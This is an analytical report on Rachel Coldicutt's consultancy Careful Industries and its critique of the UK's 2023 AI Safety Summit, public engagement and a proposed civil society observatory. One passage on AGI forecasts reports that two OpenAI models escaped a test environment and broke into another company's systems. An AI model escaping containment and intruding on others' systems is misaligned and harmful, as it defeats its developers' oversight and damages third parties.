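# Careful Industries: Rachel Coldicutt's technology consultancy and its work on UK AI policy

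## What is Careful Industries, and where did it come from?

Careful Industries is a small UK research consultancy that studies how new technologies affect people and advises charities, companies and government bodies on how to respond. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology strategist, founded the firm and still runs it, according to Nexer Digital's *Rachel Coldicutt*, a 2026 conference biography. The firm has played a larger part in British debates about AI than its size would suggest. In October 2023, days before the UK government's AI Safety Summit, it and its sister organisation hosted the AI and Society Forum as an alternative to the summit. The forum brought together 150 people, mostly from civil society (charities, unions, campaigns and community groups). Since then, Coldicutt has argued that AI policy should give the public interest as much weight as the views of companies and technical researchers.

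She came to the subject from publishing, broadcasting and the arts. Her first jobs were in lexicography, as dictionaries and encyclopaedias were moving to CD-ROM, and she later edited for Microsoft's encyclopaedia Encarta and ran a BBC website for teenagers. In some of her later projects, she invited the audience to make part of the work. Every Object Tells a Story, for the Victoria and Albert Museum and the broadcaster Channel 4, put 1,600 museum objects online and invited people to add their own stories. At the Royal Opera House, where she became head of digital media in 2008, she helped stage an opera composed through Twitter.

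Her policy roles came later. Connected Life Summit's *Rachel Coldicutt OBE*, another speaker biography, lists her as a non-executive director of Ofcom, the communications regulator, from 2020 to 2023. She has also sat on a sub-committee of the Digital Inclusion Action Committee, which advises the government on people who lack the means or skills to get online, and on an expert group for the National Data Library, a government plan to make public-sector data easier to use. The job she held between her arts work and these advisory posts explains the most about Careful Industries.

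### Doteveryone and consequence scanning

Martha Lane Fox, a co-founder of the travel site Lastminute.com, set up the think tank Doteveryone in 2015, and Coldicutt became its chief executive that year. It first focused on opening up access to the internet, then moved on to what it called responsible technology, which meant persuading companies to think about the harm their products might do and helping regulators to keep up.

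Doteveryone also ran polls, surveying about 2,500 people in Britain for the 2018 edition of *People, Power and Technology*. Half said the internet had made life a lot better for people like them, but only 12 per cent said it had been very good for society. In the 2020 edition, which surveyed about 2,000 people, those who saw a positive effect made up 81 per cent for people like them and 58 per cent for society. The rise doesn't necessarily mean opinion had improved, because the 2020 figures include milder positive answers as well as strong ones. In both years, more people saw a benefit for people like them than for society. Only 19 per cent of the 2020 sample thought technology companies designed products with users' best interests in mind. These findings are about trust and can't show how much harm the products did.

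Doteveryone's main policy proposal, from 2018, was an Office for Responsible Technology. Almost a hundred UK bodies had some part in regulating technology and data, but they were poorly connected. The new office would have left them in place and built up their technical skills. It would also have gathered evidence on how technologies were affecting people and helped members of the public get redress when something went wrong. No government created it in that form.

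Doteveryone devised consequence scanning, a workshop method for companies, and published it in 2019. The method suits teams that build software in short cycles, because they can run a session whenever they plan a new feature, without an outside ethicist.

Suppose a food-delivery company wants to show customers a live map of their courier. The product manager calls in an engineer, a designer, someone from customer support and someone who deals with the couriers. They first write down each consequence the feature might have, intended or not, on a separate note. The intended consequence is that customers come to the door on time. The unintended ones are that customers can see where a courier goes after the drop-off, couriers may ride faster because they're being watched, and customers may blame couriers for a restaurant's slow kitchen.

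The team then sorts the notes by how much control it has. It can act on the first problem by switching the map off on delivery. It can influence the kitchens, for instance by asking restaurants for better estimates. Riding speed depends on traffic, pay and habit as well as the map, so the team may decide that it can only monitor accidents and complaints. Next it picks out the good consequences to strengthen and the bad ones to reduce, assigns each task to a named person, and keeps a record to review at the next session.

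What the team can learn from the exercise depends on who attends. Without a courier there, the team has to guess what couriers would object to. The method also gives nobody the power to stop a launch, so a company can list a serious harm, file it under "monitor" and launch anyway.

In July 2019 Coldicutt announced on Doteveryone's site that it was hiring a new chief executive, and her last post on the site dates from that November. Doteveryone closed in 2020. Several of its ideas carried on in her new firm, most clearly the habit of anticipating consequences. In *Rachel Coldicutt*, a 2022 podcast interview with Barratt, Mortensen and colleagues, she described the firm's work as tracing the second- and third-order effects of a change and then adjusting the change to get better outcomes. She called this building in "anticipatory care" and contrasted it with the industry habit of acting first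 and apologising later.

The firm calls its own version relational foresight. Foresight is the structured study of possible futures, and in the relational kind researchers combine expert knowledge from the top with experience from the ground. In one early project, researchers worked with observers from across civil society to sketch three futures for 2036, on repair between generations, climate care and spiritual development. The question about consequences is much the same as the one a product team would discuss, but far more people get to answer it, and they need not work for the company building the product.

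Careful Industries also continued Doteveryone's use of polling, a little awkwardly, since Coldicutt had told Barratt and colleagues that there is no general public, only many publics with many opinions. Two years after she said this, the firm published a study of digital identity schemes that drew on nationally representative polling. It reported the results by generation, ethnicity and nationality, which is at least consistent with her point. Doteveryone had also wanted a public body to collect evidence of harm, and in 2024 Coldicutt revived that idea in her plan for a Digital Civil Society Observatory.

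### Two companies, three names

Careful Industries is the consultancy. Promising Trouble was its sister social enterprise and worked on community tech, which is hardware or software that benefits a community group and that the group influences or controls. Careful Trouble was the joint name for the two organisations, as explained in *Rachael Burton*, a staff biography from Watershed, the Bristol arts centre where one of the team used to work.

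Careful Industries and Promising Trouble were separate limited companies. Careful Industries' *Privacy Notice* for the Community Tech website gives their registration numbers and lists Promising Trouble as active from 2021 to 2025. The consultancy is older and was publishing by 2020, when it organised a civil society response to the government's National Data Strategy and worked on a study of charities and technology in the first months of the pandemic. In Careful Trouble's *2023 in review* (2023), its head of operations counted 2023 as the fourth year in business, which also suggests a start in 2020. The business grew from just Coldicutt to six people during 2021 and reached nine in 2023.

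The two companies shared all their staff and infrastructure but differed in the kind of work they did and where the money went. Coldicutt told Barratt and colleagues that the consultancy made "a little bit of money" from clients and put it into Promising Trouble. The consultancy wrote long reports, and Promising Trouble tried to turn what they had learned into projects that would probably never make a profit, such as free internet access in south London social housing. Promising Trouble also had outside money. Its two major partners were Power to Change, a trust that backs community businesses, and Impact on Urban Health, a London health charity.

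Promising Trouble showed signs of financial strain before it closed. In the newsletter *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires*, Coldicutt (2023) advertised for a chair who could help it become "more financially robust". Its first board met in September 2024 and still had no treasurer, according to Careful Trouble's *Noticings 8*. The vacancy was still open on 19 December, when Careful Industries' *Noticings 11* (2024) mentioned it in a list of the year's highlights.

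About six weeks later, Careful Industries' *Noticings 12* (2025), dated 3 February, announced the closure of Promising Trouble and the departure of three staff. The last event was a gathering of 70 community tech practitioners in London, where the team handed its network of practitioners to Matt Dowse at the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, a university research centre. The announcement gave no reason for the closure. Power to Change, one of Promising Trouble's two major partners, had signed up for two years in 2022, so that partnership would have ended in 2024 unless it was extended. Its loss may have contributed to the closure, but this is a guess from the dates. The practitioner network continued under Dowse.

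Careful Industries continued alone and narrowed its services to research, policy work, and AI training and consultancy. In 2025, Coldicutt started a separate organisation, the Society for Hopeful Technologists, for people who work in the technology industry.

### Who pays for the work

The best public record of the firm's income is Careful Trouble's *2022* (2022), a review of the year that names the funders and clients for each project but not the amounts. The newsletters and Careful Industries' list of publications, *Reports*, cover some later work. The table lists the main organisations and what they worked on with either company. Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, also supported a review by the firm.

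| Organisation | Work | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to Change | Research on community tech in 2021, then a two-year partnership from 2022 | Careful Trouble |
| Impact on Urban Health | Research on internet access and health; an affordable broadband pilot in south London | Careful Trouble |
| National Lottery Community Fund | Civil Society Foresight Observatory, from 2021 | Careful Trouble |
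| Open Society Foundations | Study of foresight in the digital rights movement | Careful Trouble |
| Wellcome Trust | Nine-month study of data and health, with researchers in Latin America, Africa and Asia | Careful Trouble |
| Genomics England | Ethical ways to make its data more diverse | Careful Trouble |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Study of online safety technology, with Ipsos and Perspective Economics | Careful Trouble |
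| Frontier Tech Hub, which works with the Foreign Office | Uses of Web3 (blockchain-based services) in aid and development | Careful Trouble |
| Nominet, the .uk domain registry | Young people's use of essential digital services | Careful Trouble |
| Royal Academy of Engineering | Foresight report on engineering and complex social problems | Careful Industries |
| British Academy | Coldicutt's essay on a Digital Civil Society Observatory, 2024 | Careful Trouble |
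| Phoenix Court | Green paper on neighbourhoods and innovation, 2025 | Careful Industries |

None of these is a pooled fund, in which several foundations put money together to support a whole field. In *People Not Code*, her essay for the British Academy, Coldicutt treated the lack of such funds as a national problem. She argued that UK groups working on digital issues had little influence on policy, and that low funding had almost certainly made this worse. Groups in the United States and Europe could turn to networks of funders, but she wrote that no such network existed or funded activity in the UK. For the United States, she cited ten foundations that together committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest in November 2023, and for Europe, the European AI and Society Fund, whose backers had supported €7.5 million of work since 2020.

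The two examples are very unequal. The European fund is worth less than €2 million a year across a continent, which one large British foundation could match, and the American network was still forming when its backers announced it. Coldicutt also gave no total for what UK groups receive, so her essay is better evidence of how funders organise themselves than of how much they spend. She also had a stake in the argument, since her own organisation was an obvious candidate for such money.

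It is less clear whether the gap remains. The essay describes the spring of 2024. Since then, the firm's known funders, including Phoenix Court, have still been single organisations paying for single pieces of work. That fits her complaint, but one small firm's client list is weak evidence about a whole sector, so I would not repeat "no such funder groups exist" as a fact about 2026.

Relying on commissions has caused Careful Industries some problems. Coldicutt wrote in a review that her recommendations for the culture department's online safety study "didn't make it into the final draft", so she published some of her thoughts on a blog instead. She also wrote that the firm can't often share its work in public. The firm paid for the last part of the Civil Society Foresight Observatory itself, which allowed the project to reach its final report.

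Coldicutt told Barratt and colleagues that people who ask for help with ethics very often want an excuse to continue something that is probably bad, and that the job is then to negotiate with them. A consultant can change a project from inside, which a campaigner usually can't, but she needs the client's goodwill to do it.

The funders that the firm named for 2022 and 2023 include no large AI developer, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest for a critic of the industry. Its ties to government are more awkward, because departments have been clients, Coldicutt sits on official advisory groups, and ministers are the main target of her policy papers. She has still been outspoken. Two weeks after the summit, she opened the newsletter in which she reported on the AI and Society Forum by reminding readers that the firm was available for hire. The firm also sells its scepticism. By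 early 2025 it was offering training, with tickets from £200, to organisations that wanted to "cut through the hype" about AI.

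## Why did it object to the 2023 AI Safety Summit?

The AI Safety Summit was a meeting of governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, hosted by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defined AI safety broadly, as preventing or reducing harm from AI of any kind, including psychological and economic harm. But the summit would deal mainly with frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day.

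Officials set the summit's scope with a grid that plotted AI systems by potential harm and by whether they were narrow, meaning built for a single task, or general. The scope covered frontier models and a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which might include a model that designs medicines if it could also design a poison. It excluded lower-risk narrow systems and less advanced general models. Discussion would centre on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The government left bias and discrimination to other international and domestic processes, so a recruitment program that marked down women would have fallen outside the summit's focus.

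### Coldicutt's case against it

Coldicutt (2023) published her objections in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* on 7 October, less than four weeks before the summit. She argued that AI safety is mainly a matter of power and influence, and that technologists tend to mistake it for a technical puzzle. A Financial Times columnist had just wished for a "political Alan Turing" to crack the code of safety. Coldicutt replied that safety was a question for the whole of society.

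The doubtful part of this is "mainly", because Coldicutt gave no reason to think the technical work mattered less than the politics. If a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, people would have to discover that by testing the model and find a way to prevent it, whoever was in charge. But testing can't settle how much risk is acceptable, whether a company may release the model anyway, or who gets to check the company's results. Those are political decisions, and Coldicutt was right that a meeting of technical experts and chief executives has no special claim to make them.

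She also warned that whoever wrote global rules for AI would gain global power, including the power to set new norms outside existing social contracts. The Bletchley summit produced no such rules, and the declaration that governments signed there was not binding. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) reported in the week before the summit that ministers had already played down talk of a global regulator. Coldicutt expected the event to be more about geopolitics and attracting business to Britain than about the detail of governance. Her warning is consistent with that forecast because it concerned what would follow if the push for global rules succeeded, but this also made it a weak argument against this particular meeting.

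Her more immediate complaint was about the guest list. The press release announcing the summit quoted five companies and nobody from universities or civil society. She and others spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more open, but by October she thought they had failed.

Coldicutt wrote that the official guidance on the summit's scope was vague in some places and oddly specific in others. She objected that "dangerous capabilities" and "cutting-edge LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind chatbots) weren't technical terms. She was half right, since AI safety researchers were already writing about dangerous capabilities that year but had no agreed threshold for one. The definition of frontier AI had a similar problem, because the frontier moved whenever a company released a better model. The UK government acknowledged that it was still working out where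 the frontier was.

The newsletter also contained a jibe that an extremely cynical person might link Sunak's sudden interest in technology to jobs after the election. Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, one of the AI companies at the summit. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the role.

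### Who got in

Coldicutt gave figures to support her complaint in a 2024 British Academy essay proposing a Digital Civil Society Observatory. She wrote that no UK-headquartered civil society organisation was reported as attending the summit, while ten of the 120 organisations present were UK technology research organisations.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) has 120 entries: 46 under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 governments other than the host's, and seven multilateral bodies. Companies were about a third of the list. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry entries had their headquarters in the United States. The list doesn't show who spoke, and on the second day Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

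Thirteen of the 46 academic and civil society bodies are British. Coldicutt's figure of ten research organisations is plausible, depending on how one classes a government research funder and two policy institutes. The list contradicts her claim about civil society. She counted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, as a research organisation. But on the first day of the summit, it and other attendees signed a statement as "civil society participants". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) has 12 signatories, including two other British organisations: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Responsible AI UK, a research programme. An organisation can do research and also belong to civil society, which Coldicutt's essay defined as the space outside the family, the market and the state. The Ada Lovelace Institute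 fits that definition.

A narrower version of her claim is true. The list includes no trade union from any country, and no British campaign group, community organisation or charity that helps people directly. That matters because a courier sacked by an algorithm is far more likely to have gone to a union than to a research institute. The communiqué's signatories, who were at the summit, also wrote that the government had invited only a small subset of civil society and that they couldn't speak for the many communities affected by AI.

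Coldicutt also reported that ministers in the technology department had held policy discussions with more than 50 AI and consulting firms in the run-up to the summit, a figure she took from a Politico newsletter. She compared this with the "handful" of civil society organisations publicly consulted in the weeks before. The two figures cover different periods, and she gave no count of ministers' meetings with civil society, so the comparison suggests an imbalance but doesn't establish its size.

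The government did some consultation before the summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a round table with civil society groups, and officials took questions from the public on social media. The government also held four official preparatory events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society, none of which is a union or a campaign group. People who attended these events could comment on the agenda, but officials had already set its scope. Coldicutt reproduced the government's scope diagram in her newsletter on 7 October, four days before the first event.

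### The open letter and the forum

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals made the same complaint in an open letter to Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the digital rights charity Open Rights Group organised the letter. The signatories objected that the event was closed and that they considered it too focused on speculation about remote threats to humanity's survival. They listed harms that people already faced, including dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing. In the full text, which the TUC published, they asked for the communities most exposed to such harms to have an equal say.

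It isn't clear whether Careful Trouble signed the letter. The organisers' announcement, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), lists the main signatories, including Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* adds several unions and the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch. Neither mentions Careful Trouble, Careful Industries or Promising Trouble, but both name only some of the signatories. The letter has a clearer link to Coldicutt's own event the next day, where all three of the letter's organisers were due to speak.

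That event was the AI and Society Forum, which Promising Trouble produced at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October. The team organised it in just under a month. It offered 154 free tickets to campaigners, activists and people with direct experience of the problems, and let them shape most of the day's agenda. The turnout was roughly the same as the summit's, which the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023) put at 150.

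Forty contributors ran 18 sessions on subjects including racial bias and stereotyping, automation in schools, money and power in the technology industry, labour organising, and the use of AI at borders and in the justice system. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the datasets used to train AI, gave the keynote. Some speakers discussed what people could do with AI themselves. In Careful Trouble's review of the year, Anna Dent, Promising Trouble's head of research, recalled examples of data activism that Abdo Hassan had presented. One program recognises when Belgian politicians are using their phones in parliament and tags them on social media. Another replies to companies' tweets about International Women's Day with their gender pay gap.

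In one session, participants wrote their own agenda for Bletchley. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, explained that the organisers, from Connected by Data, started from the view that a summit is one moment in a longer process, with important work before and after it. This was a sensible way to run the exercise, since nobody could have changed the real agenda with a day to go. The forum had some contact with the governments taking part, as Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, came in the afternoon for what Coldicutt called a side conversation. The forum is the strongest evidence against any suggestion that the government couldn't find people from civil society to invite, because a small company had found 40 speakers within a month.

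### The case for the summit

The government argued that other bodies were already dealing with present harms, not that those harms were unimportant. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were all working on AI, and the UK had its own white paper on regulation. No comparable process brought governments together on the misuse of frontier models or the loss of control over them. Those risks cross borders, and the government expected models many times more powerful soon, with capabilities that even their developers would struggle to predict. A summit on every harm from AI would have repeated work under way elsewhere and left less time for these risks.

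The argument also didn't require anyone to think disaster was likely. Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it came about. He also pointed out that only the companies that made these models were testing their safety. That is close to Coldicutt's own worry about corporate power, and Sunak's answer was to build up the government's ability to test them.

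There were practical reasons for a short guest list too. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's representatives for the summit, cited the small venue and the need for a tightly focused discussion. Ciaran Martin, a professor at the University of Oxford who had run the National Cyber Security Centre, said afterwards that the alternative had been no event, rather than a better one. This is a good answer to anyone who wanted the summit cancelled, but Coldicutt had asked for a wider and more open one. A few seats for unions and campaign groups would hardly have stopped it from going ahead.

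The results partly supported the government. Twenty-eight governments, including those of China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Donelan's department told the UK Parliament that they represented a majority of the world's population and economy. The declaration was also broader than the summit's agenda. It mentioned human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, although the joint work the signatories promised was on frontier risks. The UK's four national academies welcomed the progress in a statement published by the Academy of Medical Sciences, and they also named risks from established technologies alongside those at the frontier.

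The summit gave Sunak the occasion to launch the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. He announced it in his speech of 26 October, before the delegates met, so it can't have been a product of their negotiations. The institute gave the state some means of checking what companies said about their own models. Sunak also proposed an international expert panel to report on the science of AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

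The weak point in the government's case is its assumption that other bodies were already dealing with the remaining harms. Coldicutt and McGrath (2023) noted in *How will AI large language models shape the future*, their evidence to a House of Lords inquiry that September, that the government had put environmental harms outside the scope of its white paper. The summit left them out as well. Sunak also said he wouldn't rush to regulate a technology that nobody fully understood. The communiqué's signatories had a good reply, which was that there was already a decade of evidence about discrimination, privacy lapses and other harms from existing systems. Uncertainty about future models was no reason to delay enforcing laws that already applied to current ones.

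Much of the dispute was therefore about priority and timing. The signatories of both the letter and the communiqué argued that dealing with present harms would lay the groundwork for handling later ones. Some of the remedies overlap. For example, a regulator that can demand independent tests of a welfare algorithm could use the same powers on a frontier model. People on both sides also feared corporate influence. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and took extreme risks very seriously, was invited to Bletchley and also warned that powerful technology companies were capturing the agenda.

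### The evidence to the Lords

The House of Lords inquiry was about large language models and how the UK should regulate them over the next three years. Coldicutt and Tom McGrath, a policy researcher at the firm, sent their evidence on 4 September, a month before the newsletter. They asked for more scrutiny of four things.

One concern was the limits of narrow AI, a category in which they included language models. They argued that these models predict likely text from patterns in their data, and that people trust them too much because the output sounds human. Another concern was data quality. They pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 partly on Wikipedia and on pages linked from the forum site Reddit, both of which over-represent technically minded men. They also mentioned that one man had edited a third of English Wikipedia's articles, but this is weak evidence of whose views the articles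 contain, because an edit can be as small as a corrected comma. They proposed that the government pay for more representative datasets and develop ways of auditing existing ones.

They also wanted attention to AI's environmental impact, citing an estimate that training GPT-3 had used 700,000 litres of water. They suggested that developers could reduce this impact by sending work to data centres where water and energy were less scarce at the time. Their remaining concern was companies' influence on policy. They accepted that AI businesses should be consulted, but said it was undemocratic of the government not to involve civil society in the coming summit.

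Coldicutt and McGrath combined these points in what they called a public and planetary benefit model. They argued that governments usually regulate a technology only after its harms are widespread, when many are hard to reverse. Their example was the algorithm used to set A-level results in 2020, which continued to affect young people after its withdrawal. Under their model, ministers would first say what social and environmental good they wanted from AI, then use industrial strategy and regulation to steer companies towards it. They recommended the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a starting point because its principles apply across many uses and don't depend on predicting every harm.

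The model is useful for explaining why regulation tends to come late, but less useful when two benefits conflict. A data centre, for example, might help researchers find new medicines but take water from a town that is short of it. Coldicutt and McGrath disliked treating risk and opportunity as opposing forces, but someone would still have to decide whether to build the data centre, and they gave no rule for deciding.

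Despite its evidence, the firm was not heard in person at the session it wrote about that November. In *AI for Public and Planetary Benefit*, a post on its website, Careful Trouble complained that the Lords had invited experts from industry and the regulators but very few from civil society. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* reports 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written submissions in total.

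### "Conscious machines" and the forecast about AI

The Lords evidence is weakest on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Coldicutt and McGrath dismissed the "hype and speculation" about its effects by saying that "conscious machines are the preserve of Hollywood rather than computing labs". The firm repeated the line in its November post.

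AGI is about what a system can do, while consciousness is about whether there is anything it is like to be that system. A program might do every task in an accountant's office and feel nothing, while a mouse probably feels a great deal and can't do any of them. Never building a conscious machine therefore wouldn't show how capable AI will become. The summit's two main concerns don't depend on consciousness either, because a model that feels nothing could still help someone attack a power station or act against its developer's instructions.

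The evidence also contained a claim that the kind of AI behind language models was "not truly general purpose". That claim has held up poorly. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score in a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Mathematics is only one field, so the result doesn't establish that a model is general. But language models now also work as agents that write software and carry out long tasks, and there has been a reported loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, according to Fortune (2026).

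The incident is relevant to both of the summit's main concerns, because the models got past the limits their developer had set and used skills that would be just as useful to a human attacker. That strengthens the case for the kind of meeting the government held in 2023. Still, none of this proves that catastrophe is close, and one break-in is far less serious than a permanent loss of control over AI.

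Coldicutt and McGrath's forecast matters most to their case for treating language models as narrow tools and AGI as a distraction. The open letter relies on a similar forecast when it describes existential risks as remote speculation, a description that is harder to defend now than it was in 2023. The objections about water use, unrepresentative data and the absence of unions don't depend on how capable AI becomes. Coldicutt's argument about power doesn't either, and it gets stronger if the forecast was wrong, because control over a very capable system is worth more than control over a weak one.

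## How does it think the public should shape AI?

Governments usually find out what people think about AI through opinion polls or citizens' juries, in which a small group, often chosen by lot, hears evidence and agrees on recommendations. In her British Academy essay, Coldicutt called the results useful but incomplete. A polling company writes its questions to a client's brief, and a jury works on a question its organisers have already defined. She concluded that in both cases decision-makers are shaping public engagement rather than people shaping technology.

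She gave the example of policing, where a government survey found broad support for the use of AI. She saw growing evidence that AI can make policing less accurate. The survey may still have measured opinion correctly, because respondents may not have known about the problems, or may have known and not minded. *Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies of Connected by Data, has a better example. They suggest that people might accept software that sends patrols to streets with many recent burglaries, but reject software that leads to more stop and search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities. A survey question about "AI in policing" doesn't distinguish between these uses.

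Coldicutt also worried that someone could manipulate the results, especially on new subjects that people know little about. She cited a study by Bechtel and colleagues, an odd choice because its title refers to "the limits of framing effects" on prominent, contested issues. Her point still holds if AI wasn't yet such an issue in 2024, but it weakens as people become more familiar with the technology.

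### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel on AI is a good test of her objection, because its organisers were sympathetic and it dealt with the summit she had criticised. Connected by Data ran it in the week of the AI Safety Summit, funded mainly by the Mozilla Foundation. The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery, chose 11 members to reflect England's mix of ages, ethnicities, places and familiarity with AI. They included retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

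Over four days, the members went to sessions of the AI Fringe, a programme of events held alongside the summit. They questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. On the last day they spent the morning working on recommendations, then presented them to people from industry, government, universities and civil society. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), the organisers arranged all this in six weeks, which weakens the usual excuse that public engagement takes too long.

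*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists the panel's seven recommendations. Members asked for a global governing body for AI that included citizens, a UK system with citizens central to its decisions, and a continuing national conversation in which the panel would carry on. They wanted to raise awareness of AI across society and to retrain workers, perhaps using a tax on employers to fund the retraining. They also called for inclusive collaboration on a vision of life with AI, and for openness from everyone involved. As an example of openness, they suggested a kind of flight recorder for AI models, which would protect a company's secrets but let the company share the record when something went wrong.

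Coldicutt's objection helps explain some of this list. The organisers had asked members to imagine how the public might take part in decisions about AI, so the call for more public involvement was partly a response to that question. The evidence members were shown also affected their views. Tennison and Davies reported that members were mostly afraid of AI at the start and grew more hopeful as they learned its limits, such as ChatGPT's inability to answer questions about that day's weather. Chatbots can now look up the weather, so a panel today would need a different example and might feel differently about AI by the end.

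But the members only partly shared their hosts' views. There were only 11 of them, too few to represent the country, and they were concerned about both present and future harms. When they reviewed the summit and the Fringe, they wanted to hear more about climate, current harms and the power of technologists, as the summit's critics did. They also wanted practical safety systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction, and they were glad that the Bletchley Declaration had acknowledged AI safety. The open letter to Sunak, by contrast, had treated extreme risks as remote speculation.

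Nobody was obliged to answer the members of the People's Panel on AI, though an official from the technology department had joined one of their discussions and the deputy head of techUK called their event the most important of his week. Two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit that December. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) reported a policy brief and monthly Zoom meetings, but the organisers had promised their time only until the end of March and were looking for sponsors. A year later, Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, discussed the panel alongside consultations for the Paris AI summit and wrote that such activities "remained firmly on the margin". This lack of influence is a different problem from the one Coldicutt described, and better questions wouldn't have fixed it.

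### A Digital Civil Society Observatory

Coldicutt's alternative is an observatory, a permanent public body that would start from problems people already talk about, without waiting for anyone to commission a question.

It would work from weak signals, the early and easily missed signs that a larger change or harm is coming. A signal might be a food bank's handwritten list of what it needs, a story one youth worker tells another, or a faith leader's lingering worry. Community groups act on these signals every day but seldom record them in a form that a civil servant would see.

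The observatory's staff would look for patterns in these signals and combine them with ongoing research across civil society. They would study anything that looked serious through in-depth qualitative research, such as long interviews with the people affected. They would treat the technology and the people and institutions around it as one system, which is what Coldicutt means by "sociotechnical".

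The observatory would publish assessments of how particular technologies, products and services affect society. It would also propose policies, including examples of good uses of technology, and train regulators, companies and public services. A significant share of its budget would go to the groups supplying the signals, which matters because a food bank is unlikely to have time to write reports.

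The technology department would sponsor the observatory, and the Treasury and the National Lottery Community Fund would each pay half. Coldicutt wanted it to have equal standing with the AI Safety Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which does research in data science and AI. She noted that each institute had received £100 million from the government, but she gave no budget for the observatory. The lottery funding is a weak point because the fund gives grants to community groups, which might otherwise have received that money directly.

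### The trial run for relational foresight

Careful Industries had already tried something similar on a small scale with its Civil Society Foresight Observatory, which was meant to help funders and charities anticipate change. The firm developed relational foresight for the observatory.

The method in *A Constellation of Possible Futures* begins with official predictions. Coldicutt, Williams and Barron (2021) took a paper by the consultancy McKinsey that described working from home as a boost to productivity. They asked how that future would look to someone delivering the extra productivity from the kitchen table, and what would change if the forecast included unpaid care and Long Covid. Under their plan, researchers would collect similar accounts from observers across civil society and develop them into possible futures. They would then map the gaps between these and the official futures,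 and look for points where a funder or charity could step in.

The three researchers chose to work with civil society organisations rather than directly with groups of citizens. They argued that citizens' juries and similar groups need "official" permission, because people in power usually convene them to discuss problems those people can already see. Organisers also tend to want agreement, which can hide the differences that a researcher looking for weak signals most needs to notice.

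Careful Industries' *Belonging, Care, and Repair* describes the pilot, which consisted of workshops with 13 civil society thinkers and foresight practitioners in autumn 2021. The firm recruited these observers and designed the sessions, so it influenced them much as a jury's organisers influence a jury. The pilot also provides little evidence about whether an observatory would detect harm. Coldicutt and colleagues described foresight as a method that doesn't try to predict events accurately. An observatory that warns regulators has to be right reasonably often, and nobody has tested whether the method can achieve that.

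### What the AI Safety Institute might miss

Coldicutt thought the observatory was necessary partly because the AI Safety Institute couldn't do the same job. The institute had called its approach to societal harms "technically grounded". It would start from technical audits, use data on usage and incidents, and focus on the direct impact of advanced AI. She replied that a small team of researchers, engineers and social scientists couldn't guess or model the many circumstances of ordinary people, and that their method would overlook second- and third-order effects.

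Suppose a council introduces a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. A tester can measure the direct effect, the quality of the answers, by asking it a thousand questions. If the answers are good, fewer people visit the local advice centre, and the council closes it. Some residents who came in about a form used to end up telling an adviser about a violent partner, and now they have nowhere to do that. The adviser could have predicted this loss, which testing the chatbot wouldn't reveal.

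Since then, the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has done more social research. In the summer of 2025, its *Navigating the uncharted* described plans for a new Societal Resilience Team. The team started with overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. Its methods include experiments on how people use AI in real settings. The institute acknowledged that it lacked reliable evidence on how and why people in different sectors were using advanced AI, and with what effect, which is close to Coldicutt's complaint.

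Some of the institute's results count against Coldicutt's expectation that it would overlook slow, indirect effects of AI. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen presented the institute's studies of nearly 100,000 people interacting with AI systems. The experiments that followed people over time found a pattern like addiction, in which participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

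Social research is still a small part of the AI Security Institute's work. Only a handful of the roughly 40 posts on its blog between February and October 2026 are mainly about how people use AI or how it affects them. These include an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents and a pilot study of productivity at work. Many of the other posts deal with cyber attacks, the behaviour of AI agents and ways of testing models.

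The institute's scope is a bigger limitation than its methods. Its resilience team studies frontier AI and chooses harms it thinks it can track. An old police database would fall outside that scope, however good the team's social science became.

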